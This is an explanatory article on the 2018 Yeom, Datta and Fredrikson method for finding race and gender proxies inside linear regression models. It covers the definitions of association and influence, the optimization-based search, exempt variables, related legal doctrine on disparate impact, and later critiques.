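# Finding proxies for race and gender in linear regression models: the 2018 paper by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson

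## What a proxy is, and how the earlier work found proxies in classifiers

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a method for finding the parts of a linear regression model that act as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on which a decision should not depend. A linear regression model predicts a number, such as a risk score, by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The paper defines a proxy, turns the search for proxies into an optimization problem, and tests the search on two law enforcement datasets. Its definition grew out of work that Datta and Fredrikson had published with three colleagues the year before on classifiers, which sort people into categories (grant the loan, refuse the loan) instead of predicting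 a number.

Deleting the race column before training often fails to keep race out of a model, because other columns carry the same information. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a zip code predicts race fairly well, and if race would have helped to predict past loan approvals, the zip code will help nearly as much. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever correlations lower the error.

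Under US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Duke Power had discriminated by promoting only workers who had finished high school. This requirement held back black employees and was a poor measure of who could do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. An employer can still defend a practice with unequal effects by showing business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it.

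Federal agencies have lately backed away from the disparate-impact doctrine. An executive order told them to "deprioritize" enforcing it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and the Justice Department has declared the employment guidelines unconstitutional. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule in force since July 21, 2026 removes the doctrine from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination. Two nonprofit groups sued over that rule in October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate-impact liability remains under Title VII, the employment statute, and under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

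Demographic parity, a common statistical test for disparate impact, requires two groups to receive the same average outcome. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least four-fifths of the other's. A model can pass the parity test and still discriminate. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, a policing model that discriminates against one race is "repaired" by lowering the risk scores of arbitrarily chosen members of that race until the averages match. Those whose scores were not lowered are as badly off as before. The Supreme Court has ruled that equal averages are not a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim. Forcing the averages to match without asking whether the gap was justified may even count as intentional discrimination. An auditor therefore needs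 to know what inside the model produces a gap, and also what discrimination the model might contain when there is no gap.

### Four ways to decide on a loan

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) argued for examining the inner workings of a classifier, using four imaginary rules for granting home loans as examples. Each rule is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. In the examples, a bank serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly black ones, and an applicant's interest in a loan, high or low, is unrelated to race.

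Under explicit use, the bank bases its decision directly on race. Under inferred use, it lends only in the white zip codes. Under no use, it lends in one white zip code and one black one, without inferring race from the zip codes, although it could have. Under the masked rule, it favours the white zip codes but hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably turn them down.

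Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose that each zip code has the same number of applicants and is entirely white or entirely black, and that half the applicants everywhere have high interest. For the mask to work perfectly, the bank must offer loans to the high-interest applicants in the white zip codes and to the low-interest applicants in the black ones. (If it lent to every white applicant and merely added the uninterested black ones, white applicants would still come out ahead.)

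| Rule | White applicants offered a loan | Black applicants offered a loan | Does a test inside the rule reveal race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Inferred use | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| No use | 50% | 50% | No |
| Masked use | 50% | 50% | Yes |

An auditor cannot distinguish the harmless rule from the masked one by comparing outcomes by race, because the figures are identical. Checking which inputs matter does not help either, because the zip code matters in both. The rules differ in an intermediate step of the masked rule, where the bank in effect determines whether the applicant is black and then acts on the answer. The auditor needs the model itself to find that step.

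### The definition

Datta and colleagues split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes the result of that computation as an input. In the masked rule, the intermediate computation is the test "is this a black zip code?", and the rest is the same tree with a blank in place of the test. A program has proxy use if, in at least one such split, the intermediate result is a proxy for the protected attribute and also affects the output.

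Under the strictest definition, a proxy is an intermediate result that matches the protected attribute perfectly and could change the output in at least one case. Real proxies are imperfect and some influences are trivial, so the earlier work instead measures how closely the result matches the attribute and how much it influences the output, and sets a threshold for each.

For association they used normalized mutual information. With X as the intermediate result and Z as the protected attribute, it is

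d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once Z is known. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once X is known, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 when X and Z are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The labels don't matter, so a test that gives 0 whenever Z is 1, and 1 whenever Z is 0, is still a perfect proxy.

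The measure has to run both ways because almost any protected attribute can be predicted from enough columns taken together. A one-way measure would therefore flag nearly every machine-learned model, along with the harmless loan rule above. In the made-up town, the zip code determines race, so H(Z|X) is 0. But race leaves one bit of uncertainty about the zip code, and the pair carries two bits, so the raw zip code scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The narrower test "black zip code or white?" scores 1. In a town with 1,024 such zip codes, the raw zip code would score only 0.1, while the narrower test would still score 1. The measure is meant to pick out the part of the input that corresponds to race and leave the rest alone. As a result, a detailed input can determine race exactly and still fall below the threshold. The method then finds the proxy only if the step that extracts race appears as a separate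 expression in the program.

Influence is a probability. Draw two people at random and run the model on one of them. Run it again on the same person, but with the intermediate result taken from the other person. The influence is the chance that the output changes:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[ p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′)) ]

where p₁ is the intermediate computation, p₂ is the rest of the program, and X and X′ are now the full sets of inputs for the two people. In the masked rule the other person comes from the opposite group half the time, and each such swap flips the decision, so the influence is 0.5.

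A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use when some intermediate computation has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The masked rule qualifies with an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, even though its final decisions have no association with race. Yeom and colleagues kept both conditions but changed the measures of association and influence to suit models that output numbers.

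### Why the definition depends on how the program is written

Two programs that always give the same answer would seem to deserve the same verdict. Datta and colleagues tried to build a definition on that principle and proved that it cannot work. They listed four properties that a notion of proxy use ought to have:

- Explicit use: if the protected attribute is itself an input, and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use.
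- Preprocessing: if the model has proxy use, it still has it after someone replaces an input with a formula that always gives the same value.
- Dummy: adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs carry no information about the protected attribute, the model has no proxy use.

Their theorem is that no definition based only on input-output behaviour satisfies all four. The trouble is that a proxy can cancel out.

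In a simple example, U and V are fair coin flips, and the protected attribute Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A model receives all three values and outputs 1 when V and Z differ. Z affects the output, so this is explicit use. If the model instead computes Z from U and V, it still has proxy use by the preprocessing property. But its output equals U for all four combinations of flips, so by the dummy property V can be removed as an input. U alone carries no information about Z, so by the independence property the model has no proxy use, which contradicts the result from the preprocessing property.

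Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the program as written. A program that computes Z as an intermediate step has proxy use, while one that simply returns U does not, even though both give the same output for every input. The drawback is that a developer can hide a proxy by rewriting the code so that no single expression computes it. Datta and colleagues set that case aside and assume that whoever runs the model cooperates with the audit.

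### Finding proxies, judging them and removing them

To detect proxies, the algorithm splits each expression off from the rest of the program in turn and estimates its association and influence from a dataset. If the same expression occurs in several places, the algorithm tries every subset of those places. Computing influence exactly would require comparing every pair of people in the data, so the algorithm samples pairs. It lists every split that passes both thresholds, and the authors prove that the search is complete relative to their definition.

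They acknowledge that their implementation can miss a combination of many expressions that each have little influence but together have a great deal. The auditor also needs data that record each person's race or gender, and an organisation that has avoided collecting such data may have to infer it.

A proxy on the list counts as proxy discrimination only if a person, in a role called the "normative judgment oracle", decides that its use is unacceptable. In a small Japanese credit dataset, for instance, a decision tree trained without gender began with a test for joblessness. That test was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the whole tree was (0.005), but a lender could well defend it as a business necessity. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, a companion paper that applies the same method to privacy, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) found that a model of school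 grades used short study time as a proxy for alcohol use. They judged this acceptable, since study time plainly bears on grades. The regression paper lets the user make part of this judgment before the search begins, by declaring one input justified.

When the person rejects a proxy, the repair algorithm tries replacing the proxy expression, or a smaller expression inside it, with a constant. If the expression is the condition of an if-then-else, the algorithm also tries replacing the branches that the condition controls. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy least among those that bring association or influence down to the threshold, then searches the program again. Each repair makes the program smaller, so the process must end.

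### Two tests

The Adult dataset holds about 48,000 records of US adults, labelled by whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Datta and colleagues treated a prediction of high income as a loan approval, removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree. The test at the root of the tree was on relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife", so the model still sorted people largely by gender at its first step. The repair replaced a test on education, deeper in the tree, with a constant. This left the relationship test in place but lowered its influence enough to bring it within the thresholds.

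This discovery is modest, because anyone who read the list of values in that column would have spotted the problem. The authors say the ideal fix is to remove the gender markers from the column. The companion paper has a more interesting result, a proxy that few people would have guessed from the column names. Datta and colleagues used the same data with marital status as the protected attribute, dropped the relationship column and retrained. The new tree contained a new proxy built from age (31 or under), sex and capital losses, with association and influence both around 0.1.

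Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) involved a promotion rule that people had written by hand. In New Haven, 118 firefighters sat exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. With n positions open, the fire department had to choose from the top n + 2 scorers. Too few minority candidates scored high enough to be considered, so the department promoted nobody. A group of test-takers sued for reverse discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

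Datta and colleagues wrote the promotion rule as a tree with one branch for each rank. The whole tree had an association with race of 0.044, while the two branches had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. No minority candidate met the criterion for lieutenant, and only three met the one for captain. (The paper has "non-minorities" here, evidently a slip.) Passing in the lieutenant branch therefore guaranteed that a candidate was not from a minority, which the combined figure partly hid. The example is a good one because the dispute was about the exams for particular ranks. But the branches' associations exceeded the whole tree's by only 0.007 and 0.016 among 118 people, with no margin of error reported, so the differences could easily be partly due to chance.

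Searching every expression is practical for a decision tree, where each expression gives one way to split the program. It is less practical for a linear regression model, which is just a sum. Because the terms can be added in any order, any subset of them can serve as an intermediate computation, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional term. The companion paper gives a worst case of 2 to the power of the program's length. A sum of 30 terms has more than a billion subsets.

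## Defining proxy use for a linear regression model

A linear regression model with n inputs has the form

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

where each X is an input, each β is a fixed weight and Ŷ is the prediction. To carry the classifier definition over to such a model, Yeom and colleagues needed a new notion of an intermediate computation, a new measure of its association with the protected attribute Z, and a new measure of its influence on the output. Z usually takes the values 0 and 1, but their results hold for any numerical attribute. An audit of towns, for example, could use the percentage of residents who are black.

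### Components

A sum has no natural intermediate steps, since the order of addition makes no difference. Datta and colleagues had already allowed for this in their software, which could test any group of terms. What Yeom and colleagues added is fractions. A component of the model is any expression

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

in which every α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps the whole term and an α of 0 drops it. An α of 0.5 keeps half and leaves the other half to the rest of the model.

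Fractions matter because the strongest proxy may include only part of a term. Suppose that Z is +1 for one group and −1 for another of the same size, and that U is independent of Z, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model adds two inputs, A = Z + U and B = −2U. Input A is a noisy measure of Z, and B on its own carries no information about Z. Adding all of B to A gives Z − U, which is as noisy as A. Adding only half of B gives Z exactly, a perfect proxy that a search restricted to whole terms would miss.

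The limits on α restrict the search to parts of the model. If α could be negative, an auditor could subtract inputs that the model adds. The audit would then measure whether the inputs could reveal Z, which they often can, rather than whether the model uses that information.

### Association

In place of normalized mutual information, Yeom and colleagues use the square of the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

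Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) · Var(Z)]

The covariance, Cov, measures how much P and Z rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how much each one varies. The result is 0 when P and Z have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect one. Squaring makes a negative correlation count as much as a positive one.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson ignore nonlinear relationships because a linear model cannot use them. An example from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) supports this. If a protected attribute equals the product of two inputs, the inputs together reveal it perfectly, but a model that can only add cannot compute the product.

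The argument is weaker once someone acts on the prediction. Suppose everyone in the first group scores 50, while half of the second group scores 30 and half scores 70. Both averages are 50, so the association is 0. If the police investigate everyone above 60, they investigate half of the second group and nobody in the first. The definition misses this difference because it covers only the linear model, not the nonlinear cutoff applied to its predictions.

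### Influence

For classifiers, influence was the chance that the output changes when the intermediate result is swapped for another person's. That definition would not work for linear regression, because almost any swap changes a numerical prediction at least slightly, so a trivial component could score as high as a dominant one. Yeom and colleagues therefore measure influence using the squared change in the prediction.

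Take one person's prediction, and replace the component P with its value for a second person drawn at random. Everything outside the component stays the same, so it drops out of the difference:

Ŷ(X) − Ŷ′(X, P(X′)) = P(X) − P(X′)

Here X and X′ are the two people's inputs, and Ŷ′ is the model with the component cut out and supplied separately. Both people come from the same population, so the difference averages 0 and its average square is simply its variance. Because the draws are independent, that variance is Var(P) + Var(P), or 2Var(P). Dividing by the same quantity for the whole model gives the definition:

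Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

The whole model has an influence of 1, but a component can have more because other terms can cancel part of it. In the example above, B has a variance of 4 and the model, Z − U, has a variance of 2, so B has an influence of 2. B is still not a proxy, because its association with Z is 0. One proxy in the paper's crime data has an influence of 14.5.

An appendix gives a second argument for variance, based on three axioms. Influence should never be negative, it should be zero only for a constant, and the influence of a sum of two components should equal the sum of their influences when the components have zero covariance. Additivity can't hold in general, because P and −P each have positive influence but their sum is zero, which has none. Yeom and colleagues prove that variance, up to a constant factor, is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms.

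The proof begins with two independent quantities, P and Q, of equal variance. P + Q and P − Q have zero covariance, so their influences add:

Infl(2P) = 2 Infl(P) + Infl(Q) + Infl(−Q)

Only the last two terms involve Q, so their total must be the same for every Q with that variance. Additivity then makes the total proportional to the variance. Q and −Q must also have equal influences. If they differed, halving Q would cut the variance part to a quarter but the difference only to a half. After enough halvings, the difference would make one of the influences negative, which the first axiom rules out.

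The choice of variance as the measure of influence depends mostly on the additivity axiom. Yeom and colleagues first consider requiring additivity only for independent components, then extend it to all pairs with zero covariance because, they argue, a linear model cannot exploit any other dependence. This extension rules out some reasonable alternatives. For inputs with a limited range, one could measure influence by the gap between a component's largest and smallest values. That measure is never negative, is zero only for constants, and adds up for independent components, but it fails to add up for some pairs that merely have zero covariance. An auditor may also care about the range, since it describes the largest effect a component can have on anyone, while variance describes the typical effect across a population.

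### The full definition and its thresholds

The definition otherwise stays the same. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if a single component has an association of at least ε with Z and an influence of at least δ. Both thresholds are greater than 0 and at most 1.

In comments published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called the definition well-founded but complained that the draft gave no guidance on choosing ε. The final paper advises against setting either threshold much above 0.05. Because association is a squared correlation, a value of 0.05 looks small but corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. For δ, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson suggest comparing the proposed value with the influence of each input on its own.

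### Is proxy use stricter than demographic parity?

Yeom and colleagues argue that avoiding proxy use is a strictly stronger requirement than demographic parity, which for a regression model means equal average predictions. To test this claim, let X₁ = Z + U and X₂ = −Z + U, with Z and U as before, and let the model be X₁ + X₂. Z cancels, so every prediction equals 2U and parity holds exactly.

| Component | Value | Association with Z | Influence |
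|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Z + U | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | −Z + U | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5Z + 1.5U | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| X₁ + X₂ (the whole model) | 2U | 0 | 1 |

X₁ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with Z, so its association with Z is 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5. The model's variance is 4, so the influence of X₁ is 2/4 = 0.5. The model therefore has proxy use at any thresholds up to 0.5, although its output is unrelated to Z.

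This confirms one half of the claim, that a model can satisfy parity and still contain a proxy. The paper makes the same point with its "repaired" policing model. The group averages match, but the repaired model still contains the original, discriminatory model as a component, whose association and influence are unchanged.

The other half of the claim is that proxy use catches every violation of parity. With Z coded as 0 or 1, the association of the whole model is tied to the gap between the group averages:

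Asc(Ŷ, Z) = (average for group 0 − average for group 1)² × Var(Z) / Var(Ŷ)

Even a tiny gap makes the association positive. The whole model has an influence of 1, so it is then a proxy for some ε above 0.

But an auditor has to choose ε, and if the gap between groups is small enough, the association will fall below it. Take a model with a single input and two groups of equal size, whose average predictions differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Var(Z) is 0.25, so the association is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225. Every component is a fraction of that input, so it has the same association. With ε at 0.05, this model has no proxy use, yet it violates parity. The claim holds if ε can be as small as necessary, but at fixed thresholds neither condition guarantees the other.

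The association also depends on the size of the groups, because Var(Z) shrinks as one group becomes rarer. With equal groups, the whole model's association reaches 0.05 when the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the gap has to be about 0.75 standard deviations. The same threshold therefore allows a larger gap when the model disadvantages a small minority.

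### When inputs cancel

In the X₁ + X₂ example, X₂ removes Z from the prediction, and there could be good or bad reasons for that. Suppose U is a person's real risk, X₁ is a police record that overstates the risk for one race, and X₂ is a survey that understates it by the same amount. Adding them is then a sensible correction. But a developer who wanted to use race and conceal it might produce the same formula. The definition flags the model in either case, because it doesn't depend on why the terms cancel.

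The flag is hard to defend here as a finding of discrimination, because everyone receives exactly the prediction they would get from a model that used only U. By contrast, the masked loan rule turned away interested black applicants, and the repaired policing model leaves some people with inflated scores. An auditor has to check what the rest of the model does with a proxy before drawing a conclusion.

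The law has no single answer on cancelling either. Tschantz wrote in 2022 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy was to bring a case only if the disparity also appeared in the final outcome, but that private plaintiffs did not have to show this.

Under a causal definition that Kilbertus and colleagues published in 2017, a model sometimes does not count as using a proxy if another input cancels the proxy's effect. As Tschantz explains it, the test is whether the prediction would change if someone set the suspected proxy to a new value and let the other inputs respond. If raising X₁ by one point causes X₂ to fall by one point, the prediction does not change and the model does not count as using X₁. If X₁ and X₂ only share a common cause, changing X₁ does not affect X₂, so the prediction changes and the model counts as using X₁. It may not be possible to tell which case applies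 from data on X₁, X₂ and Z.

The causal test is also broader in some respects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring model that puts almost no weight on an applicant's degree subject but a great deal on years of programming experience. Studying software engineering leads to more programming, so changing the degree subject would change the prediction, and the model could count as discriminating through it.

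Yeom and colleagues treat any association with Z as suspect, so they don't need a causal model, but they can flag inputs that have an obvious innocent purpose. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. The test result is associated with race, but it would be odd to call it a stand-in for race.

### When the inputs are written differently

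Merging X₁ and X₂ into a single column, S = X₁ + X₂, removes the proxy without changing any predictions. Every component is now a fraction of S, which equals 2U and has no association with Z. Allowing any order of addition made the definition less dependent on how a program is written, but whether a model contains a proxy under the definition still depends on which columns it receives.

Influence can also depend heavily on which coefficients training happens to produce. Suppose that X and X′ are two almost identical measurements of the same thing, and that training produces the model 10X − 9X′. Its predictions are nearly the same as those of a model that uses X alone. Yet the component 10X has about 100 times the variance of the output, so its influence is about 100, compared with 1 for X in the simpler model. If X has an association of 0.05 with Z, both models contain a proxy with that association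 but with very different influence.

The reasons for accepting this dependence come from the work on classifiers. Datta and colleagues judged a program as written, which avoided the impossibility theorem and gave them a definite list of expressions to search and repair. But they had to assume that the organisation was cooperative. That assumption is reasonable for a company checking its own models, but less so for a regulator, since merging columns before training is routine and need not look suspicious.

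### Small groups that an overall correlation misses

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that correlation measures an average over everyone and can miss an input that reveals the protected attribute for a few people. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a population of 100,000, and that a yes-or-no input is "yes" for 5% of the group and for nobody else. It identifies 500 people with certainty. Its covariance with group membership is 0.0045, and the two variances are 0.004975 and 0.09, so

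Asc = 0.0045² / (0.004975 × 0.09) ≈ 0.045

which is below a threshold of 0.05. The influence can be low too. If the model raises the score of each of those 500 people by two standard deviations of its output, the component's influence is 2² × 0.004975, or about 0.02. A large penalty that falls only on members of one group could therefore pass both tests.

Sharma's alternative is to divide an input's values into regions and find the region with the highest share of group members. In a simulation with 10,000 records, 20% of them from the group, Sharma compared this with several overall measures, including absolute correlation, which Sharma's paper attributes to Yeom and colleagues. In one simulated input, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of values. At the strongest setting, the highest share in any region reached 0.91, while the correlation stayed at 0.02. For a yes-or-no input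 that was "yes" for 1% of records, the share was 0.92 and the correlation was 0.19. The 2018 definition squares the correlation, which gives 0.0004 and about 0.04 for these two inputs. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, but the arithmetic above does not depend on the simulation.

For linear models, the objection matters mainly when the input is a yes-or-no variable. A linear model multiplies a numerical input by one fixed weight, so it can't single out people in a narrow band in the middle of its range. But it can single out the 500 people in the example by giving their indicator a large weight.

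European discrimination law gives a reason to care about such cases. Weerts and colleagues discuss a British case, James v Eastleigh, in which a swimming pool admitted people free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. It did not matter that most men were unaffected, because everyone the rule disadvantaged relative to the other sex was a man. The indicator in the example likewise marks only members of the group.

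Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies, which consist of one variable, from complex proxies, which need several. Their example is a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Having attended the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, but anyone who attended it and is above a certain age must be a man. Sharma tests one input at a time and acknowledges that several inputs could each pass the test and still reveal the group together. Components combine inputs, but only by adding them. A weighted sum of attendance and age would identify the older former pupils only roughly, and a linear model could treat them as a distinct group only if its data included a separate column for them.

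## Finding proxies by optimization, and exempting a justified variable

An auditor cannot apply this definition by checking components one at a time, because fractional weights make their number infinite. Even without fractional weights, one model that Yeom and colleagues test has 90 inputs, which gives 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, subsets of terms. They instead search for the most influential component among those whose association with the protected attribute is at least ε. If that component's influence is below the threshold δ, so is the influence of every other component in that group.

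The whole model has an influence of 1, so if its predictions have an association of at least ε, the model is itself a proxy and no search is necessary. If the association is below ε, a search is still needed, because other terms may be cancelling the association of a proxy within the model.

### Components as vectors

Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction, and use covariance as the dot product. The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, and a variable's covariance with itself is its variance. Squared length therefore stands for variance, and a component's influence is its squared length divided by that of the whole model. Association depends only on direction:

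Asc(P, Z) = (p · z)² / (‖p‖² ‖z‖²) = cos² θ

Here p and z are the vectors for the component and the protected attribute, the double bars mean length, and θ is the angle between the vectors. The association is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Components with an association of at least ε lie inside a double cone, with one cone opening around z and the other opening in the opposite direction from the same tip. At ε = 0.05 each cone is very wide, reaching 77 degrees from its axis.

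The coordinates come from the covariance matrix, which contains the covariance of every pair of variables, including Z. Standard methods (the Cholesky decomposition and the matrix square root) factor this matrix into the form AᵀA. The columns of A are the vectors, because their dot products are the covariances.

In the earlier example, X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = −Z + U and the model is X₁ + X₂. Two coordinates are enough for it:

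- z = (1, 0)
- x₁ = (1, 1)
- x₂ = (−1, 1)
- the model = (0, 2)

The model is at right angles to z, so its predictions have no association with Z. Its components fill a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1).

The search uses only the model's weights and the covariance matrix. For 90 inputs and Z, the matrix has 4,186 distinct entries, however many people are in the data. The paper's theorems assume these entries are correct, but in a small sample, chance correlations could push a component above a threshold or keep it below.

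### The exact search

The paper's Problem 1 looks for the longest vector that is both a component and inside one of the cones:

maximize ‖p‖²

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for every input, and ‖p‖ ≤ s · (p · z) / (√ε ‖z‖)

The vector p is the sum of the terms αᵢβᵢxᵢ. The auditor solves the problem twice, with s = 1 to find components that rise with Z and with s = −1 to find components that fall as Z rises.

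Under Theorem 1, the model contains a proxy if and only if at least one of the two solutions has influence of at least δ. A solution that meets this threshold is a proxy, since the constraints already guarantee the required association. Conversely, any proxy satisfies the constraints in one of the two runs, so the solution to that run must be at least as influential as the proxy.

With ε at 0.2, the cones in the example reach 63 degrees from the horizontal axis. The farthest point of the square inside the right-hand cone is (2/3, 4/3), which represents the component X₁ + X₂/3. Its squared length is 20/9 and the model's is 4, so its influence is 5/9, about 0.556. X₁ alone has an influence of 0.5 and an association of 0.5, well above the threshold. Adding a third of X₂ lowers the association to exactly 0.2 and raises the influence. The run for negative correlation gives the mirror image, X₂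 + X₁/3.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper suggested that Problem 1 could also be used to find the largest useful ε. As ε rises, the cones narrow until they contain only the zero component. In the example, this happens when ε exceeds 0.5, the association of X₁ or X₂ alone.

Problem 1 is hard to solve reliably, even though its constraints are those of a second-order cone program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Problem 1 is not convex, because it maximizes squared length, which is a bowl-shaped function. Such a function can have several high points along the edge of the region the constraints allow, so a solution that no small change can improve may not be the best.

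In a model with the terms Z + 2U and Z − 1.5U, setting ε at 0.05 puts every component inside the cone. The first term alone has a variance of 5, and adding a little of the other term lowers the variance because the U parts cancel. Z − 1.5U alone has a variance of 3.25, and adding a little of Z + 2U lowers that too. The two terms together have a variance of 4.25, and removing a little of either lowers it. A solver that improves its answer in small steps could stop at any of these three components.

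Stopping too soon does no harm if the component found has an influence of at least δ, because it is already a real proxy. But if the solver stops at a component below δ when another one reaches δ, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model has no proxy.

### A faster search that can raise false alarms

Problem 2 keeps the same constraints but replaces the squared length with a quantity that is easier to maximize:

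maximize c₁α₁ + c₂α₂ + … + cₙαₙ

Each c is the length of one full term, ‖βᵢxᵢ‖, which is the term's standard deviation. The new objective is linear, so the problem is a second-order cone program.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the objective is at least as large as the component's actual standard deviation. Squaring the objective and dividing by the model's variance therefore gives an estimated influence that is never below the true influence. This proves Theorem 2, that if the model contains a proxy, the estimated influence reaches δ in at least one of the two runs. If both runs fall short of δ, the auditor can be sure the model has no proxy.

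A positive result is less conclusive. In the example each term has a length of √2, and Problem 2 picks the same component as before, X₁ + X₂/3. Its estimated influence is

(√2 × 1 + √2 × 1/3)² / 4 = 8/9 ≈ 0.889

The true figure is 0.556. With δ at 0.7, the method reports a possible proxy, although no component with an association of 0.2 has that much influence. The same false alarm occurs for any δ above 0.556 and up to 0.889. At the paper's suggested δ of about 0.05, the report would be correct because the component really is a proxy.

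The estimate is exact when the terms are all perfectly positively correlated, and it gets worse as they become less correlated or cancel out. For a model with 90 uncorrelated terms of equal variance, the estimated influence of the whole model would be 90 instead of 1. Yeom and colleagues note that the overestimate has no upper limit in general.

After a positive result, the auditor can compute the true association and influence of the component that Problem 2 returned. If it passes both thresholds, the model has proxy use. If it fails either one, the model may still have proxy use, because Problem 2 maximizes the estimate and may have missed a different component with more true influence. The paper therefore treats the result as either "no proxy use" or "potential proxy use". It adds that Problem 1 often works well enough in practice, so an auditor can run both.

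### Exempting one variable

In predictive policing, it may be acceptable to consider prior convictions even if one racial group has more of them on average. For such cases, Yeom and colleagues let the user name one input, X₁, as the exempt variable. They suggest this is appropriate when the variable is directly and causally related to what the model predicts.

If a model uses only X₁, all its proxies should be exempt, and if it gives X₁ no weight, none should be. For cases in between, write P∖X₁ for the component P with its X₁ term removed. A proxy P is exempt if it meets two conditions:

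- P∖X₁ is not a proxy.
- Asc(P, Z) < Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′, where ε′ is a tolerance that the user chooses.

The condition on P∖X₁ checks that the proxy depends on the exempt variable, but on its own it could exempt a perfect copy of Z. The limit on association prevents this. Suppose that X₂ has no association with Z but X₁ + X₂ = Z. Removing X₁ from the sum leaves X₂, which is not a proxy, so the first condition alone would exempt the sum. If Z has a variance of 1 and X₂ a variance of 9, the association of X₁ with Z is only 0.1, but permission to use X₁ would have covered a component with an association of 1.

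A nonexempt proxy fails at least one of the conditions, so the auditor searches for each kind of failure separately. To find proxies that remain proxies without X₁, the auditor adds the constraint α₁ = 0. By Theorem 3, the model contains such a proxy if and only if it contains a proxy with α₁ = 0. This is because removing X₁ from the first kind of proxy produces the second, and removing it from a proxy with α₁ = 0 changes nothing. To find proxies that are too strongly associated with Z, the auditor replaces the association threshold ε with the larger of ε and Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′. Both searches are still second-order cone programs.

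Exempting X₁ does not stop the search from finding a proxy in the model X₁ + X₂. With α₁ fixed at 0, it still finds X₂, whose association and influence are both 0.5, the same as for X₁. This is awkward if X₁ is a police record that overstates risk for one race and X₂ is the survey that corrects it, because the search flags the correction but not the exempt record. An auditor who then removed X₂ would raise the association between the model's predictions and race from 0 to 0.5.

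Yeom and colleagues left the case of several exempt variables to future work, although they say it would help with models that have many closely related inputs. The search with X₁ removed would extend easily, by setting the α of every exempt variable to 0, but the limit on association is harder to extend. If X₁ and X₂ are both exempt, each may be justified on its own even if their sum equals the protected attribute Z. Limiting P's association with Z to that of the more strongly associated variable would forbid this sum, while limiting it to that of their best combination would allow it. An algorithm cannot choose between these limits, because the choice depends on whether the justification covers the variables in combination or only individually.

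The exemption is also the paper's answer to cases like Tschantz's genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, since a person who knows why the test is in the model can exempt it. The safeguard therefore depends on that person's standards. Tschantz describes the legal defence of business necessity as watered down to include almost anything that furthers a business's goals. A company that applied such a standard could exempt nearly any input that improved its predictions.

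Tschantz also reports a definition by Kraemer and colleagues, under which a variable is a proxy only if the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the variable is. The genetic test predicts sickle-cell anaemia better than race does, so it would not be a proxy and would need no exemption.

### Comparing coefficients with and without the protected attribute

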